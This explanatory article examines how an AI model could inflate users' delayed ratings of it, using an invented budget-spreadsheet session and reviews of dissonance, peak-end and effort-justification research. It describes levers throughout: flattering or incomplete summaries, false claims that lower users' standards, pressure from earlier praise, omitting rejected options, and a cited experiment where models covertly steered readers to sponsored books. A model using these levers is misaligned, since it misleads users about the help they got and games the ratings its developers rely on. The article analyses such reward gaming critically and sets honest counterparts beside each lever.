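# Psychological effects an AI assistant could use to inflate users' later judgments of it

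## What is a user's later verdict made of, and what counts as inflating it?

AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation with a user. The companies that build them need to know whether the help was good, and an obvious way to find out is to ask the user afterwards. The user's answer is a retrospective evaluation, which is a judgment of a session or a longer period of use, given after it is over. The answer is also an endorsement if the user says that, looking back, they approve of having used or relied on the assistant.

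A user's later verdict depends on more than how much the assistant helped. Psychologists have reported that people think better of things they chose, worked for or have already praised, and that a pleasant ending makes them remember what came before more favourably. Some of these findings have held up better than others. But if even a few apply to conversations with software, an assistant could get better ratings by triggering these effects while leaving its users no better off. This could happen without anyone planning it, because developers train assistants partly on signs of users' approval, and that training can make behaviour that happens to raise approval more common.

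### A session and a survey

Suppose a user's household budget spreadsheet has three faults. The grand total leaves out the last two rows, the yearly insurance premium appears in every month, and the savings column takes its income figure from the wrong month. After the user spends 50 minutes with an assistant, the total is right but the other two faults remain. A week later, the user answers the survey question "Are you glad you used it?" with a 3 on a scale of 1 to 5.

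A 3 seems about fair for one repair out of three, though that depends on how much each fault mattered and how long the user would have needed alone. The example is invented, but questionnaires like this are common. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a paper on how users evaluate sycophantic AI (AI that tells people what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or of their interests), uses one. After the conversation, participants mark on a five-point scale how far they agree that it "helped me think more deeply about the topic". They can report only whether it seems to them that they thought more deeply.

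### Experienced and remembered utility

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied the difference between how an episode feels while it lasts and how people rate it afterwards. In *Back to Bentham?* (1997), Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin revived the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's use of "utility" for pleasure and pain, called this experienced utility, and distinguished two ways to measure it. Instant utility is how good or bad a moment is, as measured by the person's report at that moment or a physiological reading. Remembered utility is the person's rating of the whole episode afterwards. From here on, "experienced utility" means the moment-by-moment kind.

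In *Living, and thinking about it*, Kahneman and Riis distinguish an experiencing self, which lives through moments of up to about three seconds each, from a remembering self, which later judges the experience and answers questions about it. Nearly all of those moments are lost. On that estimate, the spreadsheet session held about a thousand moments, and a week later the user, who remembers very few of them, gives the survey a single number. Kahneman and Riis give the example of a music lover who listens with rapture to a long symphony until a scratch near the end of the disc makes a shocking noise. The half hour of pleasure had already happened, so the scratch ruined the memory of it, although people say that such an ending ruined the experience.

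How should the moments add up, if someone had a record of them all? Kahneman and colleagues derived a rule from three conditions. Adding a neutral stretch, neither good nor bad, changes nothing; improving any moment never makes the total worse; and swapping one part of an episode for a better part makes the whole better. If these hold, the total utility of an episode is a sum over time:

U = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

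Here u(t) is instant utility at time t, and v is a function that rescales it while keeping the neutral point at zero. Suppose the user feels mild irritation (−1) for 40 minutes and satisfaction (+2) for the 10 minutes when the total comes out right. If v leaves these values unchanged, the session sums to −40 + 20 = −20. The user may still remember it fondly. Kahneman's experiments led him to the peak-end rule, the finding that people's memory of an experience depends more on its most intense moment and its end than on its length. The 40 minutes of irritation can therefore have almost no effect on how the user remembers the session.

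A developer could try to measure the experience as it happens by interrupting users at random moments to ask how things are going. Psychologists have done this with hand-held computers that prompt people during the day. Kahneman and colleagues argued that real-time reports avoid the biases of memory, but they expected retrospective questions to stay in frequent use because they are much easier to ask. Users can answer a survey sent a week later only from memory, however carefully the developer words the questions.

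Neither kind of utility measures whether the help was any good. A budget is useful if its figures are right, and the user can spend a pleasant 50 minutes, remember them accurately as pleasant, and still plan next month on a wrong savings figure. Kahneman and colleagues meant their theory for cases where a separate value judgment has already made pleasure and pain a relevant criterion, and for a spreadsheet session that criterion is minor. The user mostly wants a working spreadsheet. Whether it works depends on the file, and the user may not know if it does.

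### A formula for the answer

The formula below is this reference's own device. It is bookkeeping, and nobody has fitted it to data.

**E = 3 + (V − S) + P**

E is the endorsement, the user's answer on the 1-to-5 scale. V is the value the user remembers getting from the session, S is the standard they judge it by, and P is any pressure on what they report, such as politeness or a wish not to contradict themselves. V and S are also measured from 1 to 5, and P is zero when users report what they think. A session that exactly meets the standard gets the midpoint, 3. Results above 5 count as 5, and those below 1 count as 1. For the spreadsheet session, V = 3, S = 3 and P = 0, so E = 3 + (3 − 3) + 0 = 3.

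Each term can change while the spreadsheet stays the same. If the assistant ends with a glowing summary of the session, the user may come to believe that all three faults are gone, which raises V. If the assistant falsely says that a budget like this one takes most people a whole weekend, the user compares the 50 minutes with something worse, and S falls. If the assistant prompted the user to call it brilliant ten minutes in, the user may feel a week later that a 3 would look inconsistent, which adds to P.

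| What happened | V | S | P | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fault fixed, nothing else | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| One fault fixed, user remembers three | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| One fault fixed, user's standard has dropped | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| One fault fixed, user feels bound by earlier praise | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Two faults fixed | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

The developer hopes the last row is what happened, but nobody can distinguish it from the three rows above using the survey alone, because the survey gives only one equation for three unknowns.

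The idea that people form such judgments on the spot, by comparing what they recall with a standard, has a long history in survey research, but not everyone accepts the evidence for it. Replication Index's *A Critical Review of Schwarz and Strack's (1999) "Reports of Subjective Well-Being"* calls the support for one influential account of this kind weak and biased. The formula relies only on the more modest claim that memory, standards and pressure can each change an answer. Experiments are needed to measure how much each one does.

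Pressure is perhaps the least certain of the three when one party is a program. The Computers Are Social Actors theory, from the early 1990s, holds that people treat computers as if they were human. If so, a user might be polite to an assistant that asks about its own performance. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, directly replicated the original study and found that participants no longer treated desktop computers this way. She suggested that the theory may apply only to emergent technology. It is hard to say whether a chat assistant still counts as emergent, and politeness is only one possible source of P. A user who has already praised the assistant may want to stay consistent with that praise, even if they don't treat the assistant as human.

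Not every rise in E is inflation. Let B be the benefit the user actually got, on the same scale as V, and let S* be the standard they would use if they knew the relevant facts. An informed user under no pressure would then answer E* = 3 + (B − S*). Subtract this from the answer the survey receives, and what remains is the inflation:

E − E* = (V − B) + (S* − S) + P

A verdict can be inflated because the user remembers more value than there was, judges by too low a standard, or reports something other than their opinion. In the spreadsheet session, B and S* are both 3, so the plain answer of 3 is not inflated, and each of the three altered versions is inflated by one point. The sum of these errors can also be negative, as when a user forgets that the assistant repaired the total (V below B) and underrates the session. A reminder then raises E towards the right answer.

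### Levers and their honest counterparts

A lever is something the assistant does that raises the user's later endorsement without changing the actual benefit or the felt experience. An honest counterpart looks like a lever from outside and may raise the rating just as much, but it does so by adding real benefit or true information.

The glowing sign-off fails. An assistant that instead lists what it changed, and adds that the insurance row and the savings column are still wrong, passes, because the user can now finish the job. The list may well raise the rating if the user had forgotten about the repaired total. It may lower the rating if the user had thought the sheet was finished, and the lower rating is then more accurate. The remark about the weekend can be worded the same way whether or not it is true. If budgets like this one do take most people a weekend, the user has learned something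 true about how much they got done in 50 minutes, but if they don't, the remark counts as inflating the rating.

Pressure has no honest version, because making someone feel bound by earlier praise adds neither benefit nor information. The closest honest alternative is to remove pressure. P can be negative, as when a user has told their colleagues that they never use AI and would rather not admit that it helped. A private, neutrally worded question may raise that user's answer by making it easier to tell the truth.

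True sentences can also mislead. "I have corrected your grand total" is accurate, but if the assistant writes nothing else at the end, the user is likely to conclude that the sheet is sound. So "more true information" has to mean that the user's picture of the session becomes more accurate overall, with omissions taken into account. The condition about felt experience also needs some common sense. A warm goodbye does change the experience, but only by a few pleasant seconds in 50 minutes. If it raises the rating by a whole point, the rating gives those seconds far more weight than they had in the session.

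A fond memory is arguably a benefit in itself. Kahneman and Riis give this some support, holding that evaluation and memory are important in their own right because they play a large part in decisions and because people care about the story of their lives. This argument is strong for a holiday but much weaker for a spreadsheet, because the user is going to act on the memory. They will trust the savings column, and they may bring next year's budget to the same assistant because they remember repairs that it never made.

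### Why developers ask later at all

Asking right after the session also has drawbacks, because the user can see that the total looks right but doesn't yet know whether the budget will hold up for the month. Waiting a week gives errors time to surface, but the user's memory of the session also fades, which adds some noise to the verdict.

Memory also matters commercially because it guides what people do next, so a company that wants to know whether a user will return has good reason to ask what the user remembers. Kahneman and Riis cite a study of vacations by Wirtz and colleagues in which the enjoyment people recalled differed substantially from the enjoyment they had experienced. Recalled enjoyment, rather than experienced enjoyment, predicted whether they wanted to repeat the trip. Kahneman and colleagues imagine a patient with profound amnesia who gets an electric shock from one of his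 two toasters. The next morning he remembers nothing, so he has no preference between them.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave "having done what you came for". It also pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, and takes this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Earlier that year, an update had made the model too agreeable. After rolling it back, OpenAI changed how it uses feedback and said it was improving how it measures long-term, real-world usefulness, not just whether users liked an answer in the moment.

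The first of these aims would serve the budget user well. They came with three faults and left with two, and a developer who could count faults would see that improvement. Return visits are weaker evidence. If people come back because of what they remember, a lever that raises V may also raise return visits, and agreement between the two measures would not show that the assistant had helped.

In the same post, OpenAI announced gentle reminders to take a break during long sessions, and their design bears on P. OpenAI's picture of one shows two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". A user who wants to take the break but wasn't much helped has no neutral button to press. OpenAI doesn't say what happens to clicks on "This was helpful".

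Anthropic's approach focuses on reliance, which here means regular use for real tasks, as distinct from dependence, which is use that a person cannot easily reduce or that crowds out other abilities and relationships. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. It says that Claude should avoid sycophancy, and should avoid fostering excessive engagement or reliance on itself where this isn't in the person's genuine interest. It accepts reliance of a kind "that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, a user who needs a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case changes if they have said that they want to improve their own abilities. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about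 their having other sources of support.

The word "would" makes the standard hypothetical: it is what the person would say after thinking it over, presumably with the facts in front of them. A survey records what the person actually says. In the formula's terms, the constitution's standard is something like E*, a survey measures E, and a lever raises E above E*. Askell and colleagues clearly don't want Claude to exploit that difference, since they count flattery and manipulation as corrosive. But they also want people to leave their interactions with Claude "feeling better off", and people can feel better off than they are.

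Neither company claims in its statement to train on a survey sent a week later. Such a survey would be one natural way to measure either aim, and training on the resulting score would push the assistant to raise it.

### Reward and reinforcement learning

The model behind an assistant is a very large set of adjustable values that together determine how likely it is to produce any given reply. In reinforcement learning, the developer has the model try out replies, scores them, and adjusts the values slightly so that behaviour that scored well becomes more frequent and behaviour that scored badly becomes rarer. The score, called the reward, can come from many sources, including the thumbs-up a user clicks under a single reply. Over many rounds, habits that raise the score tend to grow. This can happen without the model intending anything, without anyone telling it why a reply scored well, and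 without anyone, including the developer, noticing the habit.

Now suppose the reward is E, the user's answer a week after the session. In one session the assistant repairs a second fault and gets a 4. In another it repairs only the first, ends with a glowing account, and also gets a 4. The reward is the same for both sessions, and training uses no other information about which user was better served. The score also comes a week late and covers 50 minutes of conversation, which makes it hard to determine which of the assistant's many replies affected it (the credit assignment problem). A lever that acts only through one remark early in a long session will therefore be harder for training to find than one that works in nearly every session.

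## Do people come to like a choice because they made it?

Suppose that early in the spreadsheet session the user can either repair the old file or move the figures into a ready-made template. They choose the repair, and 50 minutes later two of the three faults remain. If people think better of an option because they chose it, then a week later the user may rate the session above a 3 partly because the plan was their own. Psychologists have studied this possibility since the 1950s, mostly under the theory of cognitive dissonance, and some of their best-known evidence is weaker than it first seemed.

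### Festinger's theory

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when they hold inconsistent thoughts or act against their beliefs. Leon Festinger, who set out the theory in 1957, held that this discomfort pushes people to remove the inconsistency. The user might think both "I chose to repair the old file" and "the template would have been better". They can't take back the choice, but their opinion of the template is easier to change because it is vague and nobody will check it. They may decide that the template would have been too rigid for them anyway.

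People have other ways to get rid of the discomfort. The user may decide that a household budget isn't worth worrying about, or that the assistant talked them into the repair. The theory allows for all of these but doesn't predict which one a person will use. Blaming the assistant would lower the user's rating of it, so even if Festinger was right, dissonance wouldn't always help the assistant.

Festinger and James Carlsmith tested the theory in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959). Students spent an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. An interviewer then asked all the students, including a control group who hadn't told the lie, to rate how enjoyable the tasks were from −5 to +5.

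| Group (20 students each) | Mean enjoyment |
|---|---|
| Told no lie | −0.45 |
| Told the lie for $20 | −0.05 |
| Told the lie for $1 | +1.35 |

The students who were paid $1 liked the tasks most. Festinger and Carlsmith reasoned that $20 was enough to excuse a small lie, so the students who got it had little inconsistency to resolve. Those who got $1 lacked a good excuse and brought their opinion closer to what they had said. Daryl Bem later proposed a rival explanation that doesn't involve discomfort, in which people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour.

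Psychologists call this kind of experiment induced compliance. In later versions, they mostly varied freedom instead of money, telling some participants they could refuse and simply instructing the others to begin. People who act under orders can blame the orders, so the theory predicts that they will feel less dissonance and change their attitudes less. According to FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, a textbook chapter, early researchers such as Jack Brehm, Arthur Cohen and Joel Cooper came to consider choice necessary for the effect. If they were right, AI assistants would be well placed to produce it, because their users nearly always act by choice.

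### Brehm's experiment and its flaw

Brehm had tested choice more directly in 1956. He asked women to rate household appliances, let each of them choose one of two to keep, and then had them rate all the appliances again. On average, they rated the chosen appliance higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists call this the spreading of alternatives. According to Festinger's theory, the rejected appliance's good points make people uncomfortable because they suggest the decision might have been wrong, so people come to see fewer good points in it.

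For about 50 years, psychologists took spreading as evidence that choosing changes what people like. Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, objected that a choice also reveals what people already liked. A first rating or ranking measures someone's preferences imperfectly, and the choice adds information about them. A researcher who then sorts the items into "chosen" and "rejected" is using that information, so the measured gap between the items can grow even if nobody has changed their mind.

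In an invented example, four users rank four budget layouts, and all of them write down A, B, C, D. One user's ranking matches their true preferences, but each of the others has accidentally swapped a different pair of neighbouring layouts. A researcher then asks each user to choose between B and C, the layouts they ranked second and third. Each user chooses the one they truly prefer, then ranks all four again without mistakes.

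| User's true order | Chooses | Chosen layout's rank | Rejected layout's rank | Drift apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | B | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 0 |
| B, A, C, D | B | 2 → 1 | 3 → 3 | 1 |
| A, B, D, C | B | 2 → 2 | 3 → 4 | 1 |
| A, C, B, D | C | 3 → 2 | 2 → 3 | 2 |

On average, the chosen and rejected layouts end up one place further apart, although no user's preference has changed. If users slip as often in the second ranking as in the first, the average drift only falls to 0.875 of a place. How the researcher picks the pair matters more. The researcher offered B and C because they were neighbours in the first ranking, where slips had often made them look closer than they were. If everyone had been offered B and C regardless of their first ranking, and users slipped equally often in both rankings, the average drift would be zero.

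The flaw isn't universal. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is incorrect as stated, but recovered the result in a narrower case. They also pointed out that researchers have observed spreading in designs that shouldn't have the flaw. In one such design, participants choose without knowing which option is which, so their choice can't reveal what they already liked. Another remedy is to have a second group complete both rankings before choosing. Any drift in that group can't come from choosing, so researchers subtract it from the drift in the group that chose between the two rankings.

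*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) is a meta-analysis of free-choice experiments that avoid the artefact, and it concludes that choosing does change preferences. This is better support for the effect than Brehm's original design could provide. However, a meta-analysis overestimates an effect if null results went unpublished and so were not included. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* also describes an experiment in which participants explicitly compared the items, and it found no change in preferences after choosing.

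A change in preference can affect a survey sent a week later only if it lasts that long. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes an experiment in which people chose between similar holiday destinations and rated them again immediately and three years later. After three years they still found the chosen destinations more attractive, but only if they had made the choice themselves rather than being told by a computer what to choose. This difference fits dissonance theory, but it wouldn't by itself answer Chen and Risen's objection. A computer's instruction carries no information about what a person likes, so it couldn't produce the artefact they describe either.

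### The replication in 39 laboratories

The evidence on induced compliance has changed more sharply. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruited 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They based their design on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper that had only ten people in each group and an effect size of d = 2.40. (Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.)

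In nearly all the laboratories, students learned that their university was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees and that a committee wanted arguments in favour, which they had up to five minutes to write. The experimenter reminded one group that they were completely free to decline and had them sign a form, while another group was just told to begin. A third group had the same freedom to refuse but wrote about other topics that future committees might consider. Everyone then rated how far they agreed with raising the fees. After exclusions, the researchers analysed data from 3,822 students.

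| Group | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Support for the policy (1–9) | Felt conflicted (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, reminded of choice | 6.50 | 2.60 | 2.61 |
| Argued for the policy, told to begin | 4.44 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Neutral essay, reminded of choice | 6.91 | 2.14 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel much freer to refuse, but it made no significant difference to their attitudes (d = −0.03, 95% CI −0.10 to 0.04). Writing the essay did, as students who had argued for higher fees supported them a little more than students who had written about something else (d = 0.26). Most of the students had also given their opinion at least a week earlier, and among those students support rose by 1.00 point in the free group, 0.97 in the instructed group and 0.47 in the neutral group.

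Inconsistency alone may have produced the shift, without any need for free choice, which is close to Festinger's original idea. Students who wrote against their own view reported more discomfort and conflict than the neutral group. But the students who felt most conflicted supported the policy less than the others, and an exploratory analysis gave no sign that discomfort changed people's minds. Alternatively, the students may have persuaded themselves, since someone who spends five minutes thinking up reasons for higher fees may find one or two of them quite good. Vaidis and colleagues couldn't rule this out, and it seems at least as plausible as the dissonance explanation.

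Several psychologists published criticisms, and members of the replication team answered them. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) focuses mostly on how free the students felt in the group that was simply given instructions. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones had noticed that this group's average rating of perceived choice was near the middle of the scale. If these students felt fairly free, they may have experienced dissonance too, and the comparison would have had no proper low-choice group. Sleegers and colleagues checked earlier experiments that had measured perceived choice. The replication's instructed group did feel freer than usual, but the instructed groups in nine of the earlier studies had felt even freer, and researchers had interpreted all nine studies as supporting the theory.

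Pauer and colleagues reanalysed the replication data using how free each student said they felt, instead of what the experimenter had told them. Among students who argued for the unpopular policy, those who felt freer had changed their attitude more, as the theory predicts. Sleegers and colleagues reply that this is only a correlation. Strong views on tuition fees might make a student both feel less free during the task and change their attitude less. The theory also doesn't explain why the correlation was reversed in the neutral group.

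Other objections concerned face masks, the length of the essays and a short filler task at the start, which critics thought might have made the issue seem less important. The reply to the filler-task objection is the most relevant to chat assistants. Sleegers and colleagues argue that if a short unrelated task can eliminate the effect, the effect would disappear in most everyday situations, since people are almost always in the middle of something. The spreadsheet user, for example, has spent most of an hour on formulas, and a week of ordinary life follows before the survey arrives.

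Neither side claims that the replication refutes dissonance theory, and Sleegers and colleagues explicitly say it doesn't, because it tested only one kind of experiment. But they also examined 104 induced-compliance studies and found that the earlier ones averaged about 17 people per group, and that nobody had preregistered any of them (published the plan before collecting data). A simple two-group study would need 86 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology. With samples as small as 17, a literature can accumulate large effects that are partly due to chance. Evidence from outside the laboratory doesn't clearly support the theory either. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the replication, cites studies of military conscription and of religious movements after failed prophecies, and argues that the expected self-justification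 mostly doesn't appear.

The evidence has weakened most for the claim that reminding people they are free to choose makes them like what they did. There is still evidence that arguing for something makes people like it slightly more, though the cause is uncertain. Choosing between similar options may also make people like the one they chose more, but this effect is contested.

### What an assistant could do

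An assistant could remind the spreadsheet user, "Repairing the file was your decision." The replication suggests that this would do very little to the user's opinion of the repair, although the classic account predicts a strong effect because the reminder makes the choice harder to disown. The reminder might still affect what the user reports, since they may feel that a low rating would be an admission of bad judgment. In the formula for endorsement, that would increase P, the pressure on the answer. The replication didn't measure this, because nobody reminded the students of their choice and then asked them to rate the experimenter's help.

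Praise after the decision, such as "Repairing it was a smart call," gives the user a reason to feel good about the choice. If they believe it, the value they remember getting (V) rises. But dissonance theory doesn't clearly predict this. In Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment, the students with a good excuse changed their opinion less. Reassurance from the assistant may likewise remove the discomfort that would otherwise have led the user to persuade themselves that they chose well. If praise raises the rating, it probably does so through ordinary persuasion rather than dissonance, because the user believes the assistant knows about spreadsheets.

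An assistant could raise the user's endorsement by leaving out the rejected option, even if the user feels no discomfort about the choice. A week later, the user judges the session against whatever alternatives come to mind. If the assistant never mentions the template again, the obvious comparison is with the broken sheet they started from. Their standard S may then fall, which raises the endorsement. Spreading would also raise it, by making the chosen repair look more valuable (V up) and the rejected template look worse (S down).

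The assistant could ask, "What made repairing the file the right approach for you?" and let the user supply the arguments. This technique is less obvious, but it best fits the evidence that has held up. In the replication, students who had argued for the policy scored 0.46 points higher on a nine-point scale than those who had written a neutral essay. A proportional increase on a five-point scale is about 0.23 points, which would raise the user's rating from 3 to 3.23 on average. That is too small to notice in one survey answer, but a developer could detect it in the average of thousands. The comparison is loose because most of the students opposed what they were arguing for, whereas the user has already chosen the repair, so their opinion of it may shift less.

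### Readers whom an assistant steered to a book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes an experiment closer to the situation of an assistant's user. The researchers asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to browse a real catalogue and choose one book to receive free. Some readers used an ordinary search page, while the others talked to one of five language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. In one chat group, the assistant only showed these books first. In the other three, it tried to persuade people to pick them. One of these three groups saw no label, another saw a clear "Sponsored" label and a warning, and in the third the assistant was instructed to hide what it was doing.

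After choosing, the readers rated how confident they were that the book suited them. They could then keep the book or take $1 instead, and they could decide again after the researchers explained the experiment and revealed which books were sponsored.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Confidence in the choice (1–5) | Kept the book | Kept it after the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 3.85 | 33.1% | 31.8% |
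| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.84 | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 3.79 | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Persuasion with label and warning | 55.5% | 3.78 | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 3.76 | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Open persuasion nearly tripled the share of readers who chose a sponsored book, yet average confidence was about the same in every group. These averages include people who weren't steered, which would dilute any effect on those who were. Compared with search, persuasion led about 39 more readers in every 100 to a sponsored book. If each of those readers had ended up a full point less confident and nobody else had changed, the group average would have been about 0.39 points lower. It was actually 0.06 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

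Readers picked a book for reasons that had more to do with the sponsor than with their own taste, and afterwards they were as sure of it as anyone else. This is consistent with readers rationalising their choices, but the experiment can't show that they did, because nobody measured how much they liked the books before choosing. The assistant had also tried to persuade them before they chose, so they may already have been convinced, in which case making the choice had no further effect.

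The steered readers may also have had little to rationalise. The assistant's search tool returned the five books that best matched a request, and one of the five, picked at random, was sponsored. The sponsored book may therefore have suited the reader almost as well as the other four. Readers also paid nothing for it, so they had no expense to justify. An experiment on rationalisation would need private ratings before and after the choice, and a comparison group whose books someone else had picked.

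Salvi and colleagues take readers' willingness to keep their books as a sign of genuine conviction, and they describe the drop after the explanation as modest. It is modest as a share of all readers, at about five percentage points in each persuasion group, but most readers had taken the dollar at the outset and had no book to give up. In the group that met open persuasion without a label, about 152 readers had kept their book, and 26 of them, roughly one in six, then switched to the dollar. In the search group, 10 of about 133 did. For some readers, then, approval of the choice depended on not knowing how the assistant had influenced it, although some may have switched out of annoyance and still thought the book a good match.

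In these conversations, readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant had added caveats about the other books or described them flatly. Enthusiastic language about the sponsored book was so common that its effect was hard to isolate. These are associations, since the models' wording was not controlled and some readers may have prompted more of such language. The findings concern influence before a choice, but an assistant could just as easily describe the template flatly after the choice, a week before a survey.

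### A fair review of the decision

An honest assistant can still talk about the user's choice. It might point out that repairing the old file kept last year's figures and formulas, that the insurance row and the savings column are still wrong, and, if true, that the template spreads yearly bills over the months automatically. After such a review, a user who regretted the repair for no good reason may give a higher rating, and one who had forgotten what the template offered may give a lower one.

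Praise can belong in a review like this. If the repair was the better plan, saying so gives the user true information they can use next time. But if the assistant would also have praised the user for picking the template, the user learns nothing about the decision from the compliment, even if it sounds sincere.

It is reasonable to leave a settled decision alone when nothing can be done about it and the person hasn't asked for an opinion. Someone who has signed a lease gains little from hearing about the flat they turned down, and some people would rather make peace with a choice than keep weighing it up. But the spreadsheet user can still move to the template or ask for the two remaining repairs, and a comparison that includes the drawbacks shows them which is worth the trouble. It would have helped them even more at the start of the session, before they had spent 50 minutes on one option.

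## Do people value help more when they had to work for it?

People sometimes value an outcome more because they worked or suffered for it, which psychologists call effort justification. Festinger's theory of dissonance predicts this, because "I worked hard for this" conflicts with "it wasn't worth much", and the second thought is easier to change. The spreadsheet user has put 50 minutes into a file that still has two faults. That should count against the assistant, since the same repair in five minutes would have been better. If effort justification extends to AI assistants, though, an assistant could get better ratings because it wasted some of its users' time.

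### Initiations

Aronson and Mills (1959), in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group*, tested the prediction on 63 college women who had signed up for group discussions about the psychology of sex. They assigned the women at random to three groups of 21. Comparing real clubs wouldn't have settled the question, because the people who put up with a harsh initiation are mostly those who already badly want to join.

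Women in the severe group had to read 12 obscene words and two explicit passages from novels aloud to the experimenter, who presented this as a test of whether they were too embarrassed to take part. The mild group read five words about sex that weren't obscene, and the control group read nothing. Each woman then listened through headphones to a recording that she believed was a live discussion by her new group. The discussion was about sexual behaviour in animals, and Aronson and Mills had made it as dull as they could. The women rated the discussion and the speakers on 17 scales from 0 to 15.

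| Initiation | Discussion (9 scales) | Speakers (8 scales) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 89.9 | 166.7 |
| Mild | 81.8 | 89.3 | 171.1 |
| Severe | 97.6 | 97.7 | 195.3 |

(The control group's first two figures add up to 170.1, so one of the three is presumably a misprint.) The severe group scored about 1.4 points per scale higher than the mild group, an effect of roughly d = 0.7, but its true size is very uncertain because each group had only 21 people.

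The mild initiation made no detectable difference. Aronson and Mills suggested that a woman who had read five harmless words could dismiss the experience as trivial, so she had no need to think better of the discussion. The severe initiation raised ratings of the discussion more than ratings of the speakers, by 1.8 points per scale compared with 1.1. Similarly, hard work might improve a user's opinion of the spreadsheet more than their opinion of the assistant.

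The embarrassing reading could have raised the ratings in other ways. It might have aroused the women or made them curious about the group. They might have been relieved when the discussion turned out to be harmless, or proud of passing the test, or the discussion might have seemed pleasant by contrast. Gerard and Mathewson (1966) tried to rule out such explanations in *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group*. According to the British Psychological Society's *The initiation ceremony experiments* (2015), they gave participants three electric shocks, strong for half of them and weak for the rest. Half of the participants believed the shocks were a screening test for a discussion club, while the others thought they were just taking part in a psychology experiment. They all then heard a worthless discussion about cheating in college.

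Strong shocks led people to rate the group and the discussion higher if they thought they were joining the club, but not if they thought it was only an experiment. Relief and contrast should have affected both sets of people, so neither explains the result. Sexual curiosity doesn't explain it, because electric shocks don't arouse it. Nor does pride, because telling people that they had passed the test lowered their ratings. The remaining explanation is that people thought better of the group because they had suffered to join it. If so, extra work would improve a user's opinion of an assistant only if the user saw it as something they had to do to get the repair. Having to fill in a questionnaire first might meet that condition, but waiting for a page to load wouldn't.

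Later evidence is mixed. *What does being initiated severely into a group do?* (Kamau, 2013) repeated the 1959 experiment with 70 participants and found that the effect of a severe initiation depended on whether people also got a reward for completing it. The British Psychological Society counts this as a failed replication but gives it little weight, because the initiation consisted of subtraction problems and real initiations are much nastier. Subtraction is the more relevant test for AI assistants, though, because answering an assistant's questions is more like doing sums than getting electric shocks. *Sour grapes and sweet victories* found no consistent effect of physical exertion on how much people valued items, but cautioned that the experimenters had set the required force, so the force revealed little about what people wanted.

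Some psychologists also doubt that dissonance is the cause. Zentall, in *Animals Prefer Reinforcement that Follows Greater Effort*, reports similar effects in pigeons, which presumably don't need to justify their behaviour to themselves. He considers whether contrast is a better explanation, since food is a bigger improvement after a tiring task than after an easy one. *Counterfinality* proposes another explanation: people take a means to be more effective because it harms one of their other goals, much as a bitter medicine may seem stronger. In the spreadsheet case, the user would take a long, tedious series of questions as a sign of thoroughness and remember more value from the session (V in the formula for endorsement), without feeling any dissonance.

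### Effort in psychotherapy

Therapy is closer to an assistant's work than an initiation is, because people come to it for help. In *Reducing fears and increasing assertiveness*, Cooper (1980) tested whether effort could explain some of therapy's success. People afraid of snakes did either an anxiety-provoking therapy or physical exercises. Those who had freely chosen to take part became better able to approach a snake after either one. The pattern was the same in a second experiment with people who wanted to be more assertive.

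In *Cognitive dissonance and psychotherapy*, Axsom and Cooper (1985) gave overweight people a bogus therapy of mental tasks unrelated to weight loss. One group did demanding tasks, another did easy ones, and a third had no treatment. After three weeks, the group with demanding tasks had lost slightly more weight than the others. The difference had grown after six months, and some of it remained a year after the first sessions.

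The evidence that choice matters is weaker. In a later experiment, *The effect of dissonance reduction in psychotherapy*, 36 people with a fear of snakes all improved, whatever choice they had been given. This fits the replication in 39 laboratories, where reminding students that they were free to refuse made no difference to their attitudes. Neither experiment directly contradicts the weight-loss result, which came from varying effort. But that result would be more convincing if other researchers had repeated it with large groups.

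These experiments measured weight and behaviour rather than opinions of the therapist. If pointless tasks really did help people lose weight, those people benefited, and a high rating for the outcome would be accurate even though the therapy was bogus. Caring more about a goal can plausibly make someone eat less. But valuing the spreadsheet more doesn't correct the error in its savings column, unless it leads the user to check the file again.

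### Things people make themselves

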